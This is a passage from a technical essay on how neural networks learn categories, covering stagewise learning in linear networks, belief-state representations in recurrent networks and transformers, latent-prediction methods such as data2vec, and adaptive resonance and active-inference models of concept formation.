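| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
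| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between canaries and salmon because it accounts for differences among more items and more properties. Saxe and colleagues show that broader distinctions are also stronger in other data where properties pass down a family tree with occasional mutations.

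During training, the network acquires each mode separately. Let a be the strength that the network has given to a mode so far. It is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, and each of these grows in proportion to the other. If the two start out small and equal, then

da/dt = 2a(s − a) / τ

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, speeds up as a rises, and slows again as the error s − a runs out. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀:

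a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

If two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at a₀ = 0.01, and τ = 1, each reaches half its strength at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s). This gives ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75 for the strong mode and ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30 for the weak one.

| Time | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 (12%) | 0.03 (3%) |
| 0.75 | 2.01 (50%) | 0.04 (4%) |
| 1 | 3.53 (88%) | 0.07 (7%) |
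| 2.3 | 4.00 (100%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 4 | 4.00 (100%) | 0.97 (97%) |

At time 1, the network has nearly finished learning the strong mode and has barely begun on the weak one. It learns broad distinctions first because they have the stronger modes. With a single layer of weights, growth depends only on the remaining error, so both modes reach half strength at about time 0.69. Smaller starting weights make the steps more distinct. If the weak mode starts at 0.0001, it reaches half strength at time 4.61, but it still takes 2.2 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength.

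The order of learning also explains some of the network's temporary errors. Once the network has learned the first two modes of the animal and plant table but not the third, it predicts "flies" for the salmon with a value of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, although no training example showed a salmon flying. It makes the same prediction for the canary, because it has learned only the average for animals. The third mode then adds 0.5 for the canary and subtracts 0.5 for the salmon, which gives the correct values of 1 and 0. Saxe and colleagues compare the salmon error with young children's belief that worms have bones, and they prove that the single-layer network never makes such errors.

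*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) repeated the experiment with a similar hierarchy and tracked how much each training example affected the network's other predictions. These effects changed as the network moved from one stage to the next, so an example's effect depends on which distinctions the network has already learned.

### Sudden learning and graded membership

In the same equations, category membership is still a matter of degree. An item's coordinate on a distinction in the hidden layer is √a · v, and Saxe and colleagues treat v as the item's typicality.

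Suppose the network learns about three birds and three fish. A sparrow and a robin have feathers and a beak and can fly. A penguin has feathers and a beak but swims, and the fish have scales and gills and swim. One mode of this table of animals and properties contrasts birds with fish. If we scale it so that the sparrow and robin are at 1, the penguin is at 0.66 and each fish is at −0.39. The penguin is on the birds' side but closer to the fish than the other two birds are, and the network predicts typical bird properties less strongly for it than for them.

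Because the network is linear, equal steps from the penguin's activation to a trout's change the predicted properties by equal amounts, with no jump at a border, as with the multiplying layer in the earlier cat and dog example. A sudden step in learning therefore does not make the representation discrete, since the network can learn the whole bird–fish axis in a short stretch of training and still use every position along it.

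The theory does say something about where categories come from, which label training could not. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K₀ items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden in a large table of N₀ items and N_f properties that is otherwise noise. A property is present with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The network can pick out the category only if its coherence C is greater than 1:

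C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f)

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1.26, and the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, and the network does not learn it. The network learns a category without anyone specifying which items belong together or which properties matter, but someone has to supply the list of properties. In these examples, each property is either present or absent.

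People don't always go from broad categories to fine ones, either. They often name things most readily at a middle level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". For an ordinary family tree of categories, the theory always predicts an advantage for the broadest level. It predicts one for the middle level only if categories at that level are actively dissimilar in the data, so that having one category's properties makes having another's less likely.

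The theory's result on the test of identity depends on the size of the initial weights. Two networks that start from different small random weights end up with different individual neurons but nearly the same pattern of similarity between items. If they start from large random weights, the similarities differ too.

### Which learning rules reproduce the steps

Gradient descent is only one way to learn from error, and brains may use another. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, compared several on a hierarchy of eight plants and animals with 15 properties. Their network has one hidden layer, and its prediction ŷ feeds back into that layer:

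hidden activation = W₁x + γW₂ᵀŷ

The number γ sets the strength and sign of the feedback. The weights change according to the difference between the activity that the network's prediction produces and the activity that the correct answer would produce. As γ approaches zero, this learning rule becomes gradient descent. At γ = 1 it is contrastive Hebbian learning. At γ = −1 the feedback subtracts from the hidden layer, which resembles predictive coding, a theory in which higher layers cancel the activity they predict in lower ones. A second setting adds some of either Hebb's rule or its reverse to the first layer. The reverse rule weakens links between units that are active together.

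| Learning rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Clear progress from broad to fine, in four stages |
| Contrastive Hebbian | Also stepwise, with more weight on fine distinctions at the end |
| Close to predictive coding (γ = −1) | All levels except the finest arrived at about the same time |
| Strong Hebbian | Fast learning without clear steps, and a hidden layer that did not reflect the hierarchy |
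| Strong anti-Hebbian | Only the broad categories within the same training time |

Milder versions of the last three rules still produced steps. Most of the rules eventually brought the error to zero, so these networks gave the same answers from different representations, as the two networks for bleggs did.

The result for Hebb's rule depends on the task. Each item had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no hierarchy for an unsupervised rule to learn. Cao and colleagues note that Hebbian learning might well progress from broad categories to fine ones if the inputs were hierarchical.

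Their version of predictive coding is also simplified, with a single sweep of feedback. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) shows that a fuller version behaves increasingly like ordinary gradient descent as the layers get wider. Earlier work had found that predictive coding gets through the plateaus between steps faster, but only in networks with more layers than units per layer, where training becomes unstable as the networks grow. The lack of clear steps at γ = −1 may therefore not hold for predictive coding in general.

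### Steps in nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues' equations are exact only for linear networks, and practical networks are not linear. The plateaus also appear in some simple nonlinear cases. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) trained chains with one unit per layer by gradient descent. Learning slowed as the chains got longer, and the loss began to fall in abrupt drops, with both linear and tanh units.

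The usual explanation is that training passes near a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. A network with tiny weights starts near one. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), researchers had seen several plateaus in deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, but earlier theory of deep nonlinear networks had always relied on treating them as equivalent to linear ones. The paper analyzes the escape from the first saddle. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified model of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. Some weights quickly line up along a single direction, while the attention weights stay close to zero until a later stage, when they start to grow.

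*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies networks that learn two yes-or-no concepts, shape and colour. It finds that with ReLU units, the course of learning depends more on similarities among the inputs and less on the targets. This weakens the link in Saxe and colleagues' theory between the properties a network learns to predict and the categories it forms.

Learning categories in steps does not give each distinction its own neurons either. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) trained ReLU networks on items whose hierarchy varied somewhat from one context to another. Most of the context-dependent neurons were active in several contexts, although the networks could have used separate neurons for each.

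Transformers also tend to learn broad categories first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial grammar with nested word categories and saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps. The broadest categories were distinct by step 24,000, the middle level by step 69,000 and the finest by step 134,000. The linear theory predicts this order, but the evidence for it here comes from two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, which can distort distances. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives the same order mathematically for a simplified model of next-word training.

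For natural language, the finer stage looks less abrupt. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) followed GPT-2, an early language model, through its training and compared the words it predicted after different verbs. The model soon distinguished classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving, where "to" introduces a recipient, and verbs of motion, where it introduces a place. It learned about individual verbs later, and gradually.

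## Learning to predict what comes next

Saxe and colleagues' network still needed someone to list the properties of every item. A network can learn from a sequence of words without such a list, because it can be trained to predict each word from the words before it.

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word. A recurrent network feeds its hidden activation back in as extra input at the next step, so the activation can carry information about earlier words. For the training text, a program generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, such as "woman smash plate", from a 29-word vocabulary and joined them without breaks. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made "cat" more like "mouse" than like "smash".

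Nobody can predict the exact next word in such a stream, so the best output is a probability for each possible next word. After six passes through the text, the network's error was 0.88 when measured against the words that actually came next, but only 0.053 when measured against the frequency of each possible next word.

For each of the 29 words, Elman then averaged the activations of the 150 hidden units over all the contexts in which the word appeared, and grouped the averages by distance. Verbs separated from nouns. Verbs that need an object separated from verbs that don't, and nouns divided into animate and inanimate, then into finer groups such as humans, large animals and breakable things. Elman called the hierarchy "soft" because some groups were far apart and others had no clear border.

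Tony Plate raised a serious objection, which the paper reports in a footnote. The hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class follow the same kinds of words. The average activations for those words would therefore be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. The remedy is to cluster the individual activations instead of the averages.

Elman's best-known follow-up doesn't remove this worry. He replaced "man" with the made-up word "zog" throughout a new set of sentences and ran the network on them without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. But the network had no trained weights for "zog", so the similarity can only have come from the words before it, which is the effect Plate described.

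### Two histories with one future

There is a general reason to expect groups like Elman's. Suppose that two histories A and B leave the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

P(future | A) = P(future | B) for every possible future

If the same continuations are equally likely after histories A and B, a predictor can be in the same internal state after both and still give the best possible probabilities. This remains true as the sequence goes on, because adding the same next symbol to both histories again leaves them with equally likely continuations. Using separate states for A and B therefore can't reduce the loss.

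In one simple random sequence of 0s and 1s, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. All histories that end in 1, such as 0111 and 1101, give the same probabilities for what comes next, as do all histories that end in 0. The best possible predictor therefore needs only two states, one for each possible last symbol, however long the history. A predictor with a single state does best by always giving 0 a probability of 1/3, because two thirds of the symbols are 1s in the long run. Its average loss is 0.637, compared with 0.462 for a predictor with both states.

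Now suppose that someone flips one of two hidden coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each flip there is a 10% chance that the person swaps coins. Let b be the probability that the next flip uses coin A. After heads, Bayes' rule and the possible swap give

new b = 0.1 + 0.8 · [0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))]

After tails, 0.8 and 0.2 trade places inside the brackets. The probability of heads on the next flip is 0.2 + 0.6b.

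| Flips so far | b | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| H | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| HH | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| HHH | 0.862 | 0.717 |
| HHHH | 0.869 | 0.722 |
| HT | 0.433 | 0.460 |
| TH | 0.567 | 0.540 |

Each additional head raises b slightly, toward a limit of about 0.872 that it never reaches. Runs of different lengths therefore require different predictions, so a perfect predictor needs infinitely many states. Although the hidden cause is discrete, with only two coins, the best internal state is a continuous quantity.

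The argument does not imply that a network must merge two activations, even where merging them would not worsen its predictions. The network may keep them distinct and have output weights that produce the same prediction from both. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's type of network on strings from a grammar with a finite number of states. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly, yet its hidden activations carried information about the entire path through the grammar that was relevant to prediction.

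### Belief states in transformers

The number b is a simple example of a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generates the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating it. Let η be the row of current probabilities. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table with the probability that the process emits x while moving from one given hidden state to another. After x,

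new η = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

For the sequence without two 0s in a row, this gives (1, 0) after any 1 and (0, 1) after any 0, whatever η was before. For the coins, it gives the formula for b.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits three symbols. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The transformer's training data contained only the symbols, but a linear map from its final activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the activations also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the pairing of beliefs and activations, all the points landed in the centre, so the fitting alone did not produce the fractal.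 *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks also represent such geometry linearly.

Another of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Only 36 beliefs about its state are possible. The activations of all layers together contained the full arrangement of these beliefs, but the final layer alone did not. Distances in this combined representation closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the differences between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

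The merging argument concerns the whole future, but the output at each position only has to predict the next symbol. Whatever the first random bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the final layer can drop the first bit. The network needs that bit again one step later, and a transformer can retrieve it from an earlier layer through attention.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes two indirect ways that training can preserve distinctions that don't affect the next token. Errors at later positions send gradients back through attention to earlier activations. The same weights also operate at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others where it doesn't help. In a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, the direct training signal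 for squares that had no bearing on the next legal moves was indistinguishable from zero, but both indirect signals were positive. Training can therefore lead a transformer to represent two boards differently even when they allow the same next moves, although probes read the irrelevant squares less accurately.

Large language models seem to form belief states about processes that appear only in their prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the models' activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. For one process, Mess3, this result can't distinguish beliefs from next-letter predictions, because each is a linear function of the other. For the other processes,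 the probes found information beyond next-letter predictions.

The team also intervened on the part of the activation that the probes had identified. Setting it to the appropriate belief left the model's predictions about as good as before, while setting it to an unrelated belief made them much worse. However, the models' activations contained enough information for better predictions than the models made. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

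### Hidden states in ordinary text

These processes generate strings of letters, but ordinary text has no known list of hidden states to compare with. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added known hidden states to generated text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The program treated the directions as a ring and moved to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text alone.

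A linear readout of the new model's activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up and 12.5% for guessing. The readout fit the ideal observer's beliefs modestly, with an R² of 0.49. On the same documents, a model trained on text in which the program could jump from any direction to any other reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the directions, and only a little came from learning their order.

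Jerpelea also asked how the eight states themselves, rather than beliefs about them, are arranged. The average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the right order. But just after a switch from direction 2 to direction 3, the activations may still reflect direction 2, which would pull neighbouring averages together. Plate raised the same objection to Elman. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two main dimensions of the data, but a weaker one remained in another plane. It accounted for 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The network had therefore learned eight states whose positions partly reflected which states could follow which.

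Some hidden variables are continuous. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one approached that curve. As the team varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a smooth, curved path.

A probe trained to identify nine values of the mean was right 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last. The values were separable without being discrete, since the weights for a mean of 350 could be estimated by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. When the team steered the activations halfway along the straight line from the average for 300 to the average for 700, the predicted numbers centred on 500 but were too widely spread. When they followed the bent path instead, the predictions stayed much closer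 to the intended bell curve. Intermediate activations thus occur naturally and have intermediate effects, which meets Gupta and colleagues' standard for continuity.

### From merging to a map

In a card game devised by Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, merging equivalent histories also produces an orderly arrangement of the states. The game has 25 positions on a grid, each with its own random set of cards. The player can stay put or move one step north, south, east or west. A network receives the current cards and the move, and has to predict the next cards. The cards themselves contain no information about the grid. The hidden activation for position s and move a is

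x = tanh(w(s) + w(a) + bias)

Let t be the position just north of s. Staying at t and moving north from s both lead to the cards at t. In the team's simulations, the trained network gave these two cases nearly the same activation. If the activations are exactly equal, then

w(t) − w(s) = w(north) − w(stay)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the starting position, so every step north shifts the position's vector by the same amount. The same holds for the other moves, so the 25 vectors must form a grid. Recanatesi and colleagues point out that the output weights could have done the merging instead, and then there would be no reason for a grid to form.

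They also trained a recurrent network to predict what five sensors would register as an agent wandered around a square arena with coloured walls. Individual neurons came to respond when the agent was in particular parts of the arena. When the same network learned to reproduce its current input instead of the next one, the neurons showed no such tuning. Prediction seems to have made the difference, since the inputs and the architecture were the same.

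For language models, Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives a similar link between prediction and distance. The output layer of a language model has a vector for each token, as a classifier's has for each class. Let D be the squared distance between the vectors of two tokens, and H the Hellinger distance between the distributions of contexts in which they occur. H runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under certain regularity conditions,

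√(1 − e^(−cD)) − error ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−CD)) + error, with error = √(ε/p)

Here c and C are positive constants, ε is the model's average prediction error, and p is the frequency of the rarer token. Tokens with identical contexts must therefore have almost the same vector if they are common enough. If ε is 0.0001 and p is 0.01, the error term is 0.1. If p is also 0.0001, the error term is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

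The relation between D and H is smooth, so it doesn't create gaps. Tokens form separate clusters only if their contexts do, and tokens with partly similar contexts end up at intermediate distances. In Wang's simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between the two kinds of distance was 0.79. This fits Elman's soft hierarchy, although Wang's theorem concerns vectors for whole word types, whereas Elman's activations also varied with context.

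### Predicting the network's own activations

The networks described so far predict symbols or sensor readings. A network can also learn to predict its own activations for a part of the input it hasn't seen. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, study when this needs less data, using an artificial language with L levels of hidden symbols. Each symbol can expand into any of m short strings of symbols from the level below. Symbol a might become 000 or 101, for example, and no other symbol can become either. The strings 000 and 101 are synonyms, because exchanging them changes nothing above them or elsewhere in the sentence. Synonyms have the same distribution of surroundings, so a learner can find them by grouping strings whose surroundings match.

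The difficulty is that a learner has to estimate those surroundings from limited data. When it predicts visible tokens, the higher-level symbols are many expansions away from the target, and each expansion multiplies the number of samples needed by m. If it predicts its own symbols at the level it has already learned, the distance is the same at every level. With v symbols per level, the numbers of samples needed grow as

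tokens: v · m^(L+1)    own activations: v · m³

For v = 16, m = 6 and L = 4, these come to about 124,000 and 3,500, ignoring constant factors. Korchinski and colleagues proved the lower figure for a clustering algorithm, under assumptions about the grammar, and found the same scaling in experiments with data2vec, an existing training method.

Data2vec uses two copies of a network, a teacher that receives the whole sentence and a student that receives it with 15% of the tokens masked. At the masked positions, the student predicts an average of the activations in the teacher's last few layers. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. At first, the useful part of the teacher's activations is mostly information about the tokens themselves, so the student learns the lowest-level synonyms. The teacher's activations then come to represent these synonyms, which become the targets for learning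 the next level.

To check that synonyms merge, the team compared two changes to the input. One replaces every string at a chosen level with a synonym, and the other substitutes an unrelated sentence. Their synonym-clustering score is positive if the synonyms change the activations less than the unrelated sentence does. The score rose from zero at all three learnable levels, and the curves for different m coincided once the team divided the number of samples by v · m³. The score stayed near zero at the top level, where no surrounding context could reveal which strings are synonyms. A positive score means that synonyms produce relatively similar activations, though not necessarily identical ones.

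A second design by the same team assigns each string a code from a learned list, or codebook, and the next level takes these codes as its symbols. With a large enough codebook, the network can give every synonym its own code, because the surroundings estimated from limited data differ slightly between synonyms. So the team had to add a loss that pulls strings with similar predictions toward the same code.

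Predicting activations has a drawback that predicting tokens does not. In next-word prediction, as in the delta rule, the target comes from outside, and no change to the weights can make it easier. But suppose that a network learns by minimising

loss = ‖prediction − target activation‖²

and produces the target activation itself. It can bring the loss to zero by giving every input the same activation and always predicting that one. Researchers call this representational collapse. The result would be a single category that contains everything.

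Recurrent predictive learning, a 2026 model of how the cortex might learn, avoids collapse in two ways. First, it divides the network into an encoder, which processes the current input with little or no memory, and a recurrent stage, which combines the encoder's outputs over time. A predictor uses the recurrent stage's activation to predict the encoder's future output. Second, the model applies a stop-gradient, which treats the target as fixed when computing weight changes. Suppose the prediction is 0.6 and the target is 1. Ordinary gradient descent would raise the prediction and also lower the target, and repeating this over many inputs tends to erase the differences between them. With the stop-gradient, only the prediction moves toward the target. This removes the direct pull toward collapse, but collapse remains possible because a constant activation would still have zero loss.

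On videos of moving cartoon animals, this network learned to represent both the kind of animal and its position, speed and orientation. A variant that made successive outputs similar represented speed and orientation poorly, even though its loss had extra terms to prevent collapse. A network can therefore avoid collapse and still lose most of the continuous information in its input.

Data2vec relies on the delay between student and teacher to prevent collapse. Korchinski and colleagues argue that as long as the teacher's activations contain something the student can't yet predict, a constant output is not the best solution. Once the student has learned the last level, collapse becomes possible. In their codebook design, collapse occurred when they removed the teacher but still let the clustering loss change the predictor, because trivial predictions are easy to cluster.

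### How much a merger costs

Prediction favours a finite set of states when the possible histories fall into a finite number of groups, and all the histories in a group give the same probabilities for what follows. The synonyms and the sequence without two 0s in a row are both examples. Prediction favours a continuous state when the best prediction depends on a quantity that can take any value in a range. That quantity may be a feature of the world, such as the mean of a bell curve, or the degree of uncertainty about something discrete, such as which coin is in use.

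The strength of the evidence affects how continuous the second kind of state looks. Suppose that the coins are far more biased, with a 99% and a 1% chance of heads, and the chance of a swap is still 10%. Over a long run of flips, b stays within these ranges:

| Chance of heads (A, B) | b after heads | b after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0.397 to 0.872 | 0.128 to 0.603 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.834 to 0.899 | 0.101 to 0.166 |

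With the milder coins, the two ranges overlap, and b can come as close as we like to any value from 0.128 to 0.872. With the strongly biased coins, the beliefs form two narrow groups, and the gap between them is about ten times as wide as either group. These groups would pass the test of separation, although b still takes infinitely many values.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that contexts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions about the future. Merging such contexts therefore raises the loss only slightly. Within the upper group, the probability of heads on the next flip ranges only from 0.83 to 0.89. Replacing each group with a single state would raise the average loss by at most about 0.005 per flip, compared with 0.174 for merging the two states of the sequence without two 0s in a row. A network with limited training or strong weight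 decay might well represent only two states here. But a perfect predictor would still respond to small differences within each group, so it would fail the test of stability.

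## Matching inputs against stored expectations

A network that only predicts can shift its internal state slightly in response to a new input, without having to decide whether the input belongs to an old category or needs a new one. Adaptive resonance theory, which Stephen Grossberg proposed in 1976 to explain how brains learn, makes this decision an explicit step. He and Gail Carpenter published the first working algorithm, ART 1, in 1987. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes dozens of later versions.

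### How adaptive resonance works

ART 1 takes inputs made of 0s and 1s, which mark whether each feature is present. For every category it stores a prototype, a list of the features that all members have shared so far. The prototype acts as an expectation about what a member looks like. When an input x arrives, the network goes through these steps:

1. It scores every prototype against x and picks the one with the highest score, w.
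2. It computes how well w matches x.
3. If the match reaches a threshold, the vigilance, the network assigns x to that category and updates the prototype. Grossberg's name for this state is resonance.
4. If the match is too low, the network rules out that category for this input (a reset) and tries the next best.
5. If no category passes, the network creates a new one.

The match is

match = |x ∧ w| / |x|

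where x ∧ w has a 1 wherever both x and w have one, and |·| counts the 1s. It is the share of the input's features that the prototype contains. For the input 1101 and the prototype 1100, the overlap is 1100, so the match is 2/3. At a vigilance of 0.6, the input passes. The overlap then becomes the new prototype, which in this case is still 1100. At a vigilance of 0.8, the input fails, and if no other prototype does better, the network opens a new category with the prototype 1101.

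The score in step 1 also affects whether the network opens a new category. The score is L · |x ∧ w| / (L − 1 + |w|), where L is a setting greater than 1. A blank category, whose prototype is all 1s, always competes with the existing ones. With L = 2 and the input 1101, the prototype 1100 scores 1.33 and the blank one scores 1.2, so the network tries 1100 first. With L above 3, the blank one scores higher, so the network opens a new category regardless of the vigilance.

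Under the delta rule, a larger error produces a larger change in the weights, whereas in ART a large mismatch leaves the existing category unchanged and sends the input elsewhere. Brito da Silva and colleagues list this divide between error-based and match-based learning among the field's open problems. At least one model, FasBack, uses both, first matching the input and then applying gradient descent to the prediction error.

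The ability to reject an input also gives each category an outer boundary. K-means, a common clustering method, by contrast assigns every point to the nearest cluster, however far away. Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter (2021), in *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks*, regard drawing an outer boundary, such as the one between red and not red, as the first step from a cluster to a concept.

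### Stable prototypes, unstable members

Grossberg wanted to solve what he called the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network that learns quickly from new examples can overwrite what it learned earlier, as the image classifiers did when they moved on to new classes. ART 1 avoids this by letting each input change only the winning prototype, and only by removing features from it. A prototype with four 1s can therefore change at most four times, and it can never return to an earlier value. The network can still learn a new pattern from a single exposure, because a blank category copies the first input it receives.

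However, a stable prototype does not guarantee stable membership. Suppose the vigilance is 0.6, L is 2, and the network receives 1101, then 1100, then 1000. The second and third inputs each have a match of 1, because the formula ignores features that the prototype has and the input lacks. The prototype shrinks to 1000. When 1101 is presented again, its match is only 1/3, so the network creates another category for it, even though the first category began with the same input. If this keeps happening, it leads to category proliferation, a well-known problem with these networks.

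One remedy, complement coding, adds the opposite of every feature to the input, so that 1101 becomes 1101 0010. Every four-feature input then contains four 1s, and missing features lower the match as much as extra ones do. In the same sequence, 1100 still joins the first category with a match of 3/4, but 1000 reaches only 2/4 and starts a new category. When 1101 returns, its match is 3/4, so it rejoins the first category.

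Fuzzy ART, the most widely used version, applies the same idea to continuous features. It replaces ∧ with the smaller of the two values at each position. With complement coding, each category becomes a box that spans the lowest and highest value of every feature among its members. The match is then

match = 1 − (sum of the box's side lengths) / (number of features)

measured after stretching the box to include the new input. The vigilance therefore limits the size of the boxes. If a single feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a vigilance of 0.8 allows boxes up to 0.2 long, so the network needs at least five categories to cover the range. At 0.9 it needs at least ten. There are no gaps in these data, so the number of categories reflects the setting and not the world. As Brito da Silva and colleagues put it, the problem of choosing the number of clusters has turned into the problem of choosing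 the vigilance.

The categories also depend on the order of the inputs. For example, suppose ART 1 receives 1100, 1101 and 0101, again with a vigilance of 0.6. If 1100 comes first, 1101 joins it, and 0101 then needs its own category. If 0101 comes first, 1101 joins that instead, and 1100 is left alone. Two networks given the same data in different orders can therefore form different categories, which makes them unreliable on the test of identity. Some later versions set the order of presentation in advance. Another, biased ARTMAP, responds to a wrong prediction by temporarily shifting attention among the features.

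### Spare slots for new concepts

*An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2020) compares probabilities where ART uses a threshold. Active inference is a theory in which the brain keeps a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations and uses both learning and action to keep the model's predictions accurate.

The simulated agent sees animals that are big or small, grey or colourful, and have wings or gills. Each of the eight combinations is a different animal; for example, a sturgeon is big and grey with gills. The agent has eight slots, and each slot stores the probability of each feature for one animal. An empty slot gives all features roughly equal probability. The agent isn't told which animal it is seeing, so it infers which slot is the cause and learns by counting the features that occur with that slot.

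The empty slot serves the same purpose as the vigilance. Suppose the agent knows every animal except the sturgeon, each known slot gives a probability of 0.95 to each of its animal's features, and all slots are equally likely beforehand. A sturgeon differs from a whale shark only in colour, so the whale shark slot gives it a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045, and no other known slot gives it a higher one. The empty slot gives each of the three features a probability of 0.5, and so gives the sturgeon 0.5³ = 0.125. This makes it the best explanation, and its counts begin to describe sturgeons. If the known slots gave their features a probability of only 0.75, the whale shark slot would be the best explanation, at 0.141, and the agent would treat the sturgeon as an odd whale shark.

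In the simulations, an agent that lacked only the concept of a sturgeon learned to identify it every time after about 50 exposures to the animals. An agent that lacked all four bird concepts learned them well in six of eight runs but overgeneralised in the other two, for example by taking most parrots for hawks. An agent that had to learn all eight animals from scratch averaged 81% accuracy after 2,000 exposures. Agents that could already tell birds from fish reached 93 to 98% in seven of eight runs, so learning the broad distinction first seems to help with the finer ones.

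The agent also used its spare slot only when it needed to. One agent knew seven animals and saw only those for 80 trials, during which its eighth slot stayed empty. It filled the slot when a hawk appeared.

After learning, the agent may have spread its counts over slots that it doesn't need. A method called Bayesian model reduction compares the full model with simpler ones in which some slots are improbable from the start, and it picks the one that the agent's experience best supports. Smith and colleagues tested whether this recovers the true number of animals, in 100 runs for each number:

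| Animals shown | Runs that kept the right number of slots | Most common wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 6 (31 runs) |
| 6 | 69 | 7 (18 runs) |
| 5 | 80 | 6 (16 runs) |
| 4 | 45 | 5 (30 runs) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 (89 runs) |
| 2 | 0 | 5 (57 runs) |

When the agent had the correct feature probabilities from the beginning, the method found the right number in every run. The failures therefore come mostly from what the agent learned about each animal. When it saw only one kind of bird and one kind of fish, it used two or three slots for each. Merging these duplicates would free slots for new animals, but Smith and colleagues leave that for future work and, in their simulations, only identify slots that the agent could reset.

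### Is filling a slot the same as creating one?

The agent never gains a slot. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the process "effective" expansion, because the agent uses more slots while the total stays the same. One objection is that the agent can't represent every category separately if the world has more categories than the agent has slots. Say that a slot represents a category if it is the best explanation for every member of that category. Then either every category has a slot, in which case at least two categories share one and the agent can't tell them apart, or some category has no slot, and the agent assigns its members to more than one concept.

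People run into both problems but seem to overcome them. Someone who has always lumped crows and ravens together can learn to separate them, and people readily acquire concepts such as "podcast" that nobody had a century ago. According to the objection, the model only adjusts numbers inside a structure its designers supplied, so it can't explain where the structure comes from.

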